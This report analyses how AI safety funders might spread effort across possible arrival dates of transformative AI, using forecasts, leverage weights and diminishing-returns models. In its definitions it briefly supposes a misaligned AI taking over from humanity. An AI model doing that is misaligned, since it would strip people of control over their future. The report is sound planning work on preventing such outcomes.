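# Hedging AI safety work across possible arrival dates of transformative AI

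## What does it mean to hedge AI safety work across arrival dates?

AI safety work aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, through technical research on the systems and through the laws, company rules and institutions around them. Much of it prepares for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. Nobody knows when that will happen, and serious forecasts range from next year to the next century. Hedging across arrival dates means dividing money and effort so that the work as a whole does not depend on any one date being right.

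The date matters because projects differ in their payoff delay, the time between starting work and having an effect. An employee who persuades an AI company to test each model before its staff rely on it may see results within months. A plan for supervising AI systems with existing techniques could be ready about as quickly, though it would become outdated as the systems changed. A doctoral programme takes perhaps four to six years, and its graduates then need time to produce anything useful. Building a community of safety researchers in China means finding professors, students, funders and official tolerance, which could easily take a decade. The philosopher Toby Ord compares this with the growth of AI governance, a field Allan Dafoe was trying to found when the two first met about ten years ago. Ord did not know what the phrase meant then, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

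If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the doctoral programme and the Chinese research community will have contributed almost nothing. If it arrives in 2040, the company will have rewritten its testing policy long before then, and people who began their training in the late 2020s may be doing most of the work.

### When AI counts as transformative

Ord considers AI transformative once it brings dramatic, civilisational change. For example, AI might be able to take over from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Or it might have made half of all people permanently unemployable, or doubled the global rate of technological progress.

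These need not happen together; research could run at twice its old speed while most people kept their jobs. Ord grants this but keeps the loose definition because he wants to know the date by which safety work must have produced results. A sharper test, such as AI able to replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, can depend on the last 1%, which people may reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons unrelated to danger. The loose definition seems right for planning, but under it two people who both say "ten years" may be forecasting different things.

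The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates several of the events that people might mean by the arrival of transformative AI: a system with particular capabilities, its impact on the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, a visible takeover, and a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. For anyone choosing projects, the point of no return is probably the deadline, and it could pass before daily life looks very different.

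This report counts arrival by the end of 2029 as early, from 2030 through 2036 as middle, and after 2036 as late. The cutoffs are about three and ten years from December 2026. People who have "short timelines" expect early arrival. Most careful forecasters hold a timeline distribution, a set of probabilities for each possible arrival date, rather than naming a single year.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

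In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts sharply towards early arrival. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of short timelines, is a co-author.

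Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors ran several extrapolations, which gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer at under 4%. That surprise gives them good reason to keep some probability on dates they do not favour, and their figures do leave a 35 to 65% chance that the automation of white-collar work comes in 2028 or later.

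The forecast also assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The group adopted this assumption for its forecasts from then on in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August. Governments or companies might slow AI down, so a funder who thinks a slowdown has a real chance should move some probability from the early period to the later ones, even if every technical judgement in the forecast is correct.

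The August document also shows how one forecaster, Brendan Halstead, adjusted for a model's limits. He was forecasting a lesser milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model gave a 70% chance of reaching it by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident, partly because the model left out some factors, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The November revision has made his numbers out of date, but his concern about omitted factors still applies.

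On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, about 1,900 forecasters put the first general AI system at November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. That range starts in the early period and ends near the close of the middle one. The snapshot dates from the second half of 2026, probably before the November revisions. For a weaker form of general AI, the forecasters' central date was September 2027. They expected superintelligence about 28 months after that weaker form, with a range from about eight months to almost ten years. So even someone who knew when the weaker form would arrive would not know how soon superintelligence would follow.

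The experts still disagreed after the METR estimate. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the step after that, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, because it may require data from other fields that is slow to collect.

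In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputes the extrapolations themselves. One popular method projects the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work, Naam calculates that the projected lengths at an 80% success rate are 33 times what OpenAI observes and 41 times what Google observes.

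The sceptics have a poor recent forecasting record, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, Todd included, had expected less than happened. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. Those who expected too much were mostly heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to take early dates seriously, but it cannot show whether the step that Tadepalli describes will be quick, since nobody has yet taken it.

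### Why hold a broad distribution?

In March 2026, before most of this news, Ord argued that when experts keep disagreeing, people should spread their probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI over many years. He reasoned that anyone who settles on a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally informed people see the matter more clearly, though such people often do. He added that these people come from different fields and bring evidence that no single person is well placed to judge.

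His other reason was that the experts' own distributions are broad. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would match or beat the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. His distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord converted this into American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A planner who acted only on the likeliest term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

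Ord's distribution for the arrival of transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years.

By April, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had already brought his median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November revision went further. Ord's argument does not depend on a late median, because a distribution can put half its weight on the next two years and still have a long tail. It is weaker on how to divide the probability between periods. Someone who has studied the METR estimate closely and thinks Tadepalli and Naam are mistaken need not give their views the same weight as everyone else's. Ord's argument still supports the more modest conclusion that, while informed people disagree this much, it is hard to justify giving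 any of the three periods a probability near zero.

Ord also warns policymakers against two misuses of the uncertainty. One is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear, when only the bluntest responses will remain.

### The vocabulary of dividing effort

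A funder, or the field as a whole, hedges when its portfolio of projects includes some work aimed at arrival dates other than the one it thinks most likely, so that its plan does not depend on a single date. Ord uses the word more narrowly, to mean giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would warrant, because the world would be least prepared for it. He urges governments and academics to do more of this, and suspects that people already working on AI safety may do too much. In the wider sense, hedging can be toward earlier or later dates. For example, a funder convinced that AI will arrive in 2027 can hedge against later arrival by paying for a few doctorates.

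Mowshowitz argues that a plan is not good if it assumes transformative AI will arrive after 2027, or if it relies entirely on a 2027 arrival with no fallback. Applying this standard to each project separately would rule out nearly every doctorate and much emergency work. It makes more sense as a test of the whole portfolio, which can cover many dates even when each project in it serves only one or two.

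A project's leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives on a given date, leaving aside how likely that date is. Leverage depends partly on tractability, which is how much progress extra effort can make on a problem, and partly on neglectedness, which is how little effort others will have put into the problem by the time someone needs a solution. A problem that almost nobody works on today may not be neglected in this sense if thousands of researchers will take it up before 2040.

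Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of effort, given the effort already being made. It can be higher for work aimed at a less likely date. Suppose a funder thinks arrival in 2028 is twice as likely as arrival in 2040, but finds fifty capable teams preparing for 2028 and one preparing for 2040. Another team preparing for 2028 may well add less than another preparing for 2040. Some work depends less on the choice of date because its value transfers, meaning that it keeps much of its value if AI arrives on a date other than the one it targeted. Work is robust if it keeps most of its value across the whole range of plausible dates.

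### Dates, research approaches and financial risk

People in AI safety discussed research portfolios well before they argued over how to divide effort between possible arrival dates. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) wanted research teams to work from different assumptions, so that at least some of the assumptions would turn out to be right. One was about how closely future AI would resemble current systems. If it will resemble them closely, experiments on today's systems should be useful; if not, theory deserves more of the effort. Others were about method, such as whether to define a concept like harm directly or have the system learn it from human feedback, and whether to build AI as one unit or from many separately trained parts. Krakovna judged research partly by whether it covered reasonable assumptions that other groups were not working from. For this reason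 she valued the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, while noting that it was somewhat controversial.

Spreading money across research approaches is different from spreading it across arrival dates. A funder could back ten rival methods that all need eight years to mature, and none would be ready if transformative AI arrived in three. Another funder could hedge across dates while relying on a single method, by spending half its money on a tool that companies can use next year and half on training people who will improve the method in the 2030s.

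Spreading work across approaches overlaps with spreading it across arrival dates. AI that arrives in 2028 will probably resemble today's systems, but by 2036 the technology may be very different. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years ago. Funding research that does not assume today's designs therefore also prepares, to some extent, for later arrival. But a funder who considers only the range of approaches can still overlook the delays.

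"Hedge" is also a finance term. An investor may accept a lower average return in exchange for smaller swings, because losing half of one's savings hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. A funder of AI safety might instead care only about the expected amount of good its grants do, meaning the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It would then be indifferent between a certain benefit and an even chance of twice as much.

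Such a funder may still have reason to spread its money across scenarios, because work on any one of them usually has diminishing returns. The first grants for early arrival go to the best people with the most urgent projects, and later grants go to less promising people and less urgent projects. At some point the next grant may do more good if it funds work on middle or late arrival, even if the funder still thinks early arrival is the most likely. But if early-arrival work can absorb the whole budget before its returns fall that far, the funder should spend everything on it.

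## How is the chance of an arrival date weighed against what can be done about it?

The basic rule for weighing possible arrival dates when choosing projects is to multiply the probability that AI arrives in a given period by the leverage of work, meaning how much a given amount of work would achieve if AI arrived then. Suppose a funder gives early arrival a 30% chance and late arrival a 40% chance, and thinks that a year of good work would achieve twice as much if AI arrived early. Early arrival then has a weight of 60 against 40 for late arrival, even though the funder considers it less likely.

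Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to the leverage. Leverage is also harder to estimate than it looks, because it can be a product of several factors. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares a world in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027 with one in which this happens by the end of 2035. For work against AI takeover, leverage in each world is the reduction in risk that the work achieves, multiplied by how good the future would be if humans avoided a takeover. Two researchers estimated the second factor separately. One rated the 2035 future 29% more valuable than the 2027 future, and the other 54%.

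A person who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have to cut it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to have the same leverage. If that person also thought the 2035 world was twice as likely, the required cut would double, to between 2.6 and 3.1 points. The two researchers have little confidence in their numbers and admit that they might have rated the 2027 world higher on a different day.

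### Work that finishes too late

The rule is easiest to apply to the delay before work has an effect, because a first estimate needs only the probabilities. Ord once thought he had no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book about risks to humanity's survival. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including planning, getting a publishing deal, writing, waiting for publication and another year or so for readers to respond. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at 1 in 5. If the book would be worth nothing in that case and keep its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what he would have estimated without considering AI timelines.

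Losing 20% of an option's value will rarely change a decision, since a person's best option is often several times as good as the next one. Yet Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best only about half the time once they account for AI timelines. Part of the reason is that he expects AI safety to be more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of the direct work they could be doing instead. In some cases he thinks this matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

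The 80% also depends on Ord's rather late distribution. In the spring of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave an earlier forecast in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, with a median of early 2031 for "AI R&D parity". Parity is the point at which the leading AI company would be better off dismissing all its human researchers and programmers than going back to the AI of 2020. Someone who took parity as the deadline would have valued a five-year book at about half its naive value.

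Treating arrival as an all-or-nothing deadline is too simple. A book published a year before transformative AI arrives has only that year to change people's minds. But a book on how to govern advanced AI might be most useful just after the AI arrives, when governments are deciding what to do with it.

### Counting decisions instead of arrivals

Trevor Levin starts from that second possibility in *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post in Multiplier, the newsletter of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. He wants planners to ask when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Some of those decisions come shortly before a dangerous system exists and some shortly after. If humanity gets through that period, people will still have to decide how to use AI to improve or expand civilisation. Levin therefore replaces the probability of arrival in each period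 with that period's share of "decision importance", then multiplies by leverage. He calls the result the Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage distribution, or DIAL.

His shares come from a conversation with Greenblatt, who endorsed placing roughly 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. The periods roughly follow American presidential terms, so the first ends a year before the early period defined above. These shares are centred later than Greenblatt's forecasts of AI capabilities, which Levin summarises as a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. If importance is spread evenly within each period, its halfway point is around the end of 2034, almost four years after the date by which automation has a 50% chance.

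To account for leverage, Levin counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 one-third as heavily. His reasons are that if the crucial decisions come soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, and it is easier to foresee which companies and governments will make them. Multiplying gives 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, and dividing each by their total of 103.3 gives the weights in the fourth column below. The last column repeats the calculation with milder multipliers of 1.5, 1, 1 and 2/3.

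| Period | Share of decision importance | Levin's multiplier | Resulting weight | Weight with milder multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 28% |

Decision importance is probably closer than arrival dates to what a planner cares about, but it makes hedging across arrival dates harder to think about. The 40% after 2036 combines worlds in which AI arrives late with worlds in which it arrives early and people are still making important choices a decade later, so it is not the chance that AI arrives after 2036. A funder would prepare for these two kinds of world quite differently. Training young researchers to make AI safe suits the first kind, while people who have thought about how to share power and resources once very capable AI exists may be more useful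 in the second.

The share also depends on how long human decisions keep mattering. Mowshowitz considers it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will pass the point of no return during 2027, in which case the later periods would contain no important decisions. If governments instead halted frontier development in 2027, transformative AI would arrive later, but one of the most important decisions would have come early.

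### A master's degree, step by step

Levin illustrates the method with someone choosing between a master's degree in public policy and an entry-level policy job. The degree would run from January 2027 to December 2028. It would make the person 40% more effective from then until the end of 2036, and make no difference after that. For simplicity, Levin assumes that the person's impact is otherwise constant over time.

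If the person plans only for transformative AI arriving at the end of 2033, taking the job now gives seven years of work. Taking the degree gives five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is also worth seven, so the options tie. When Levin uses a distribution of arrival dates instead, the degree is only slightly better.

The next step is to weight the periods by Greenblatt's shares of decision importance. Someone who starts work now is active in all three periods up to 2036, which together hold 60% of the importance, for a score of 60. Someone who studies first misses the first 15% but has 1.4 times the effect on the remaining 45%, for a score of 63. Levin describes this as a more decisive win for the degree, though the two scores are still close.

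When he then accounts for leverage, the job comes out ahead of the degree. The job now covers weights of 44, 24 and 19, a total of 87. The degree loses the 44 and gets 1.4 times the other two, or about 61, because the student would be away during the two years when an extra worker was most valuable.

By studying, the person gives up everything they would have achieved before 2029 and gains an extra 40% of what they would have achieved from 2029 to 2036. On importance alone, the gain is 18 and the loss is 15. The loss exceeds the gain once the early multiplier passes 1.2, well below the 3 that Levin uses. At 1.5, the person's total impact is 63 with the degree and 67.5 without it. At 3, the degree would have to double their yearly impact to break even.

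Levin does not rule out taking a master's degree, which he considers a fairly flexible investment because it is valuable if the early scenario does not happen. He is more doubtful about research aimed specifically at later dates, because more people will have worked on the problem by then and researchers today have to guess what kind of AI they are preparing for.

### How much weight can the numbers bear?

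The multipliers are based on little evidence. Levin adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 internal survey. He says they may be quite wrong, and finds the arguments for more extreme ratios about as good as those for milder ones.

This uncertainty matters little to the decision about the degree, because the job comes out ahead with either set of multipliers in the table. It matters a great deal to a funder looking at the whole distribution. With Levin's multipliers, the period before 2029 has more than three times the weight of the period after 2036. With the milder multipliers, the later period has slightly more weight. Both sets favour early work, so someone with only a general sense that early work has more leverage could not easily choose between them.

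Greenblatt's shares are also uncertain. In early 2026 he nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%, and he warned in the Redwood Research post that his views were not very stable. His decision-importance figures predate the November revision by Lifland and colleagues. If the share before 2029 rose only from 15% to 18%, and the other shares shrank in proportion, the importance-only result would reverse and the degree would lose even without a leverage multiplier.

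Raising that share by as much as the forecasts have moved would be a mistake, though. Faster progress brings some decisions forward, but people will still make others after AI arrives. It is safer to conclude that the case for the degree was already fragile before considering leverage, and that the recent news has weakened it.

Delaney suggests that people who do not want to do these calculations act on roughly the 30th percentile of their timelines, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. Levin's figures allow a rough comparison, again assuming that importance is spread evenly within each period. Half of his leverage-adjusted weight falls before about the start of 2030, which is the 22nd percentile of Greenblatt's unadjusted distribution. With the milder multipliers, the halfway point is about the 40th percentile. The 30th percentile lies between the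 two, so it seems a reasonable rule of thumb for someone who has to pick one date.

However, a funder does not have to pick one date. If it planned only for 2030, it would see no value in a project that starts to produce results in 2035, even though either set of multipliers puts a large part of the weight after 2035. Delaney calls the shortcut very simplistic and agrees that, in theory, people should weigh the effects of their actions across all possible timelines.

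### Why the weights are not a budget

The weights describe only how much a unit of effort is worth in each period. How far a funder should spread its money depends on how quickly returns diminish, which the weights don't measure. A weight of 44% for the period before 2029 therefore doesn't mean that 44% of the money should go to work for that period.

Levin himself comes close to this reading when he suggests that the AI safety field may already be near the allocation his numbers imply. Those numbers imply an allocation only with a further assumption about returns, which he does not state.

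Many projects also have effects in more than one period. The policy job in Levin's example produces value before 2029 and for eight years afterwards, so it does not belong under a single date. It is better to score each project by multiplying its effect in each period by that period's weight and adding up the results. This works well for one person choosing a career, who is too small a part of the field to change the returns for everyone else. A large funder's spending does change those returns, so it has to revise its scores as it spends.

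The revision creates an opportunity to count neglectedness twice. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives career advice, breaks the good done by an extra person or dollar into three factors:

- scale, which is how much good it would do to solve the problem
- solvability, which is the fraction of the problem that people would solve by doubling the resources spent on it
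- neglectedness, which is how much one more person or dollar adds in proportion to the resources already there

Multiplying these factors gives the value of the *next* unit of effort. An estimate of leverage that includes neglectedness therefore already accounts for diminishing returns to other people's work.

A funder can count the advantage of working on early arrival twice. Suppose 1,000 people will have worked on a problem if AI arrives early and 4,000 if it arrives late, and each doubling of the workforce solves the same additional amount. One more person then achieves four times as much in the early case, which a funder might reasonably express as a leverage multiplier of 4. But if the funder then plans its budget using curves of diminishing returns that start at 1,000 people for early arrival and 4,000 for late arrival, the early curve is already four times as steep at its starting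 point. Applying the multiplier as well makes early work look sixteen times as valuable as late work, instead of four.

The funder can avoid this by leaving neglectedness out of the multiplier and accounting for it in the curves. It can also keep neglectedness in the multiplier and use the curves only to show how returns fall from their current level as it adds its own money. Either method works if the funder uses it consistently. Levin's multiplier of 3 is awkward to use with the first method because neglectedness is one of his two main reasons for it, and he doesn't say how much of the 3 it explains.

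## Why do diminishing returns favour spreading effort?

If returns were linear rather than diminishing, the hundredth grant for early arrival would do as much good as the first. A funder who cares only about the expected amount of good should then spend everything on the period with the highest weight instead of hedging, even if the next period's weight is only slightly lower.

A common alternative is to assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total effort does the same amount of good. Going from 100 researchers to 200 then helps as much as going from 10 to 20, but takes ten times as many new people.

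### Dividing a fixed budget

Let *w* be the weight of a period, *o* the effort other people will have put into preparing for it, and *x* the effort the funder adds. With logarithmic returns, work for that period is worth *w* × ln(*o* + *x*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The funder wants to maximise the sum of these values over early, middle and late arrival within its budget. Levin's weights include neglectedness, but the weights here must leave it out because *o* already accounts for it. For simplicity, each unit of effort helps in only one period.

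The slope of ln(*t*) is 1/*t*, so the next unit of effort in a period adds *w* / (*o* + *x*). If this figure were higher for middle arrival than for early arrival, the funder could do more good by moving a unit from early to middle. At the best division, the figure has the same value, *k*, in every period the funder supports. Then *o* + *x* = *w* / *k*, so the total effort in each of those periods, the funder's plus everyone else's, is proportional to the period's weight. If the weights add up to 1 and the funder supports all three periods, a period with a weight of 0.3 should end up with 30% of all the effort.

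Suppose other people are contributing 100 units and the funder has 50 to add:

| Period | Weight | Others' effort | Best total (weight × 150) | Funder's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Late | 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Early arrival has the largest weight, but the funder spends the most on middle arrival because other people have already done much of the work on early arrival.

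A budget of only 5 is too small to bring the totals into proportion. The next unit is worth about 0.008 (0.5/60) for early arrival, 0.015 (0.3/20) for middle arrival and 0.010 (0.2/20) for late arrival. All 5 units should go to middle arrival, where another unit would still be worth 0.012. Late arrival becomes equally attractive once the funder has spent 10 units. Early arrival gets nothing until the budget passes 20, when the totals are 60, 36 and 24.

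Engineers use the same mathematics to divide power among communication channels, a problem they call water-filling. In *Water Filling in Communications*, Gowers, Hill and colleagues maximise a sum of logarithms in which each channel starts from its own floor. Arrival dates can be represented as three connected tanks. Each tank is as wide as its period's weight, and the height of its floor is others' effort divided by that weight, which gives 120 for early, 67 for middle and 100 for late. Water therefore fills the middle tank first and the early tank last. In TU Berlin's *KKT Conditions and Water-Filling*, some channels get no power because their quality is too poor. Similarly, a small budget puts no effort into the early period.

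The split does not have to be exact to achieve most of the gain. If the funder with 50 units ignored what everyone else spends and divided its money 25, 15 and 10, in line with the weights, it would achieve 97% of the best possible gain. Putting everything into middle arrival would achieve 86%, and everything into early arrival 70%. A funder that is unsure of its weights can therefore avoid most of the loss by not putting everything into the most crowded period.

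Others' effort also includes future work. A funder might see 20 units going to late arrival today but expect 200 by the 2040s. It should then give nothing to late arrival, about 21 of its 50 units to early arrival and about 29 to middle arrival.

Others' spending may also be evidence about the weights. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* considers an extreme case in which all funders share the same values and know the same facts. They would move money until every cause they supported had the same marginal value, so a cause with little funding would be no better to fund than one with a lot. In the example, a split of 60, 20 and 20 would be ideal for someone with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A funder that trusts the others' judgement as much as its own might average the two sets of weights. It would then divide its 50 units into 22.5, 17.5 and 10, with early arrival now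 getting the most. If the others simply have different values, or follow fashion, the funder has no reason to make this adjustment.

### Why unknown difficulty suggests logarithmic returns

The usual argument for logarithmic returns starts from not knowing how hard a problem is. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that people solve a problem completely once they have put in a threshold amount of resources, and not at all before then. It also assumes that nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten. A rough test is that no tenfold range of difficulty should contain more than 30% of the probability.

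Suppose a safety problem will take somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years to solve, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. There is then a 25% chance that it lies between 10 and 100, a 25% chance that it lies between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Each doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

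In general, if the threshold lies between *a* and *b*, the chance of having solved the problem after *z* units of work is ln(*z*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*). The next unit raises that chance by 1 / (*z* × ln(*b*/*a*)). In the example, one more researcher-year has about a 1 in 920 chance of solving the problem after 100 researcher-years of work, and about 1 in 9,200 after 1,000. If the problem may be impossible, the funder multiplies these figures by the chance that it is possible, which lowers the curve without changing its shape.

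The formula fails when people know something definite about the difficulty. A project might combine one step of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of routine work, so the first 1,000 units cannot be enough. Or a slow but certain method might take 100,000 units, so the chance of success jumps when total effort reaches that level. A programme to inspect every large data centre, for example, involves a lot of predictable labour, so logarithmic returns describe it poorly.

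A field like AI safety contains many problems, some of which will turn out to be easy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, argues that returns to a whole field should still be roughly logarithmic if the difficulty of its problems varies over several orders of magnitude and harder problems are no more valuable on average. If as many problems take 100 to 1,000 researcher-years as take 10 to 100, solving the harder group takes ten times as much work and yields roughly the same benefit. He excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than any other.

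In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) found support for the pattern in data on drug approvals, historical research progress and experience curves, which track how costs change as producers gain practice. None of these data concern AI safety. He also warns that the logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety may be close enough to its beginning for this to matter.

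### Cotton-Barratt's comparison of "soon" and "later"

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) applied logarithmic returns to two possible arrival dates for roughly human-level general AI: "soon", meaning within 20 years, and "later", meaning in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone thought "later" was much more likely, but he wanted to know whether work on "soon" could still be worth more.

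One of his models considers only the direct value of a unit of work. It multiplies three ratios:

- how likely AI is to come soon, compared with later
- how relevant today's work would be if AI came soon, compared with later
- how much work people will have done in total if AI comes later, compared with soon

The second ratio reflects what he calls nearsightedness, since people have a better idea of what will be useful in the near future. The third follows from logarithmic returns, under which the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total amount of work.

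His other model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone increases all the work ever done on a problem by 1%, and the field then grows exponentially, the total will still be 1% higher when AI arrives. Under logarithmic returns, 1% more work is worth the same whatever the total, so its value doesn't depend on the arrival date. A unit of effort is worth more when people have done less work already, because it increases the total by a larger percentage.

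Researchers at the institute supplied the estimates. Eight estimated the probabilities after a discussion, and each of the other ratios received five estimates, made without discussion.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work by the time AI arrives, later to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
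| Work already done, later to soon | 3 | 1–10 |

The medians for direct work give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so a unit of work on "soon" is worth about three times as much as one on "later". Growth effects give 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so a unit of work on "later" is worth about 1.5 times as much as one on "soon". Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. He found weak support for doing more work on "soon", and thought work on "later" should aim mainly to attract more people and attention.

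"Soon" meant before about 2035, which covers all of what is now the early period and most of the middle one. Anyone who accepts the Metaculus forecasters' central date of November 2030 now has a probability ratio above 1 instead of 0.22. The amounts of work have changed too, so these numbers are out of date. They were also uncertain from the start, since combining the lowest estimates for direct work gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153.

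The structure of the direct-work model is more durable. It amounts to the proportional rule derived above, with weights equal to probability times relevance. The medians imply that total work on "later" should be about three times total work on "soon", but the researchers expected it to be ten times as large. Extra work on "soon" therefore looked more valuable than extra work on "later", even though "later" should get more work overall.

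People use the same reasoning to compare causes. A contributor to *Is AI safety still neglected?* reasons that if AI safety is ten times as large a problem as biological risk and returns are logarithmic, it should get ten times the resources. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), a donor guesses that AI aligned with humans has a 20% chance of being bad for animals. Work on that problem receives much less than 20% of the funding that AI safety does. If cost-effectiveness falls in proportion to the money already invested, the animal work is more cost-effective, even though the donor thinks misaligned AI is the more likely danger.

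Cotton-Barratt also notes that uncertainty about future effort strengthens the case for work aimed at later arrival. A funder that doesn't know how much work a period will receive should average the *value* of an extra unit over the possibilities, instead of calculating that value from the average amount of work. Suppose late arrival will have received either 20 or 180 units, with equal probability, and the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to that total. The average total is 100, which suggests a marginal value proportional to 1/100. But the average of 1/20 and 1/180 is almost three times as high. The chance that late arrival will receive much less work than expected is therefore a substantial part of the case for working on it now.

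### What if returns fall more slowly?

Cotton-Barratt warned that the results of his models depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. The example with 50 units also depends heavily on it. Under logarithmic returns, marginal value halves whenever total effort doubles, but the actual drop might be larger or smaller.

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* connects this percentage to the range of projects available. Suppose the quality of opportunities follows a power law, with a few excellent ones and many more mediocre ones. If a funder takes the best ones first, marginal value falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of total effort. Marginal value is then proportional to 1/*t*^η, where *t* is total effort and η (eta) measures how fast marginal value falls. η is 0 for linear returns and 1 for logarithmic returns. In 2021, Coefficient Giving,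 then called Open Philanthropy, used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell, which mainly recommends global health charities. However, Coefficient Giving treats returns to its own grants as logarithmic by default.

The table uses the same weights, the same effort by others and the same budget of 50, and changes only η.

| η | Fall in marginal value when effort doubles | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
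| 0 (linear) | None | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 23% | 43.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.3 | 28.3 | 19.4 |

At the rate used for GiveWell, returns still diminish, but the funder should spend nearly nine-tenths of its budget on early arrival and nothing on late arrival. Even a budget of 5 should go to early rather than middle arrival. The break-even point for the first unit is a fall of about 28% per doubling. Spreading effort across all three periods therefore makes sense only if returns diminish quickly enough to outweigh the difference in weights.

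It is hard to say which rate of diminishing returns suits AI safety. In a reply to the post on power laws, Cotton-Barratt still favoured his own assumption for the difficulty of important research breakthroughs. But he thought a power law might be better for opportunities to *fund* research, because a funder that advertises its money can find plenty of mediocre projects. He added that if other donors have already taken the best opportunities, the best remaining ones will be about equally good. Returns could then fall slowly for the next donor even if they fell steeply for earlier donors.

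One of his own examples in *Areas of endeavour* has a rate close to the break-even point. He imagined a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Researchers cannot tell which problems are easy, so they work on all of them at once. When total effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, marginal value fell by about 29% instead of half. With 200 problems, it fell by 47%.

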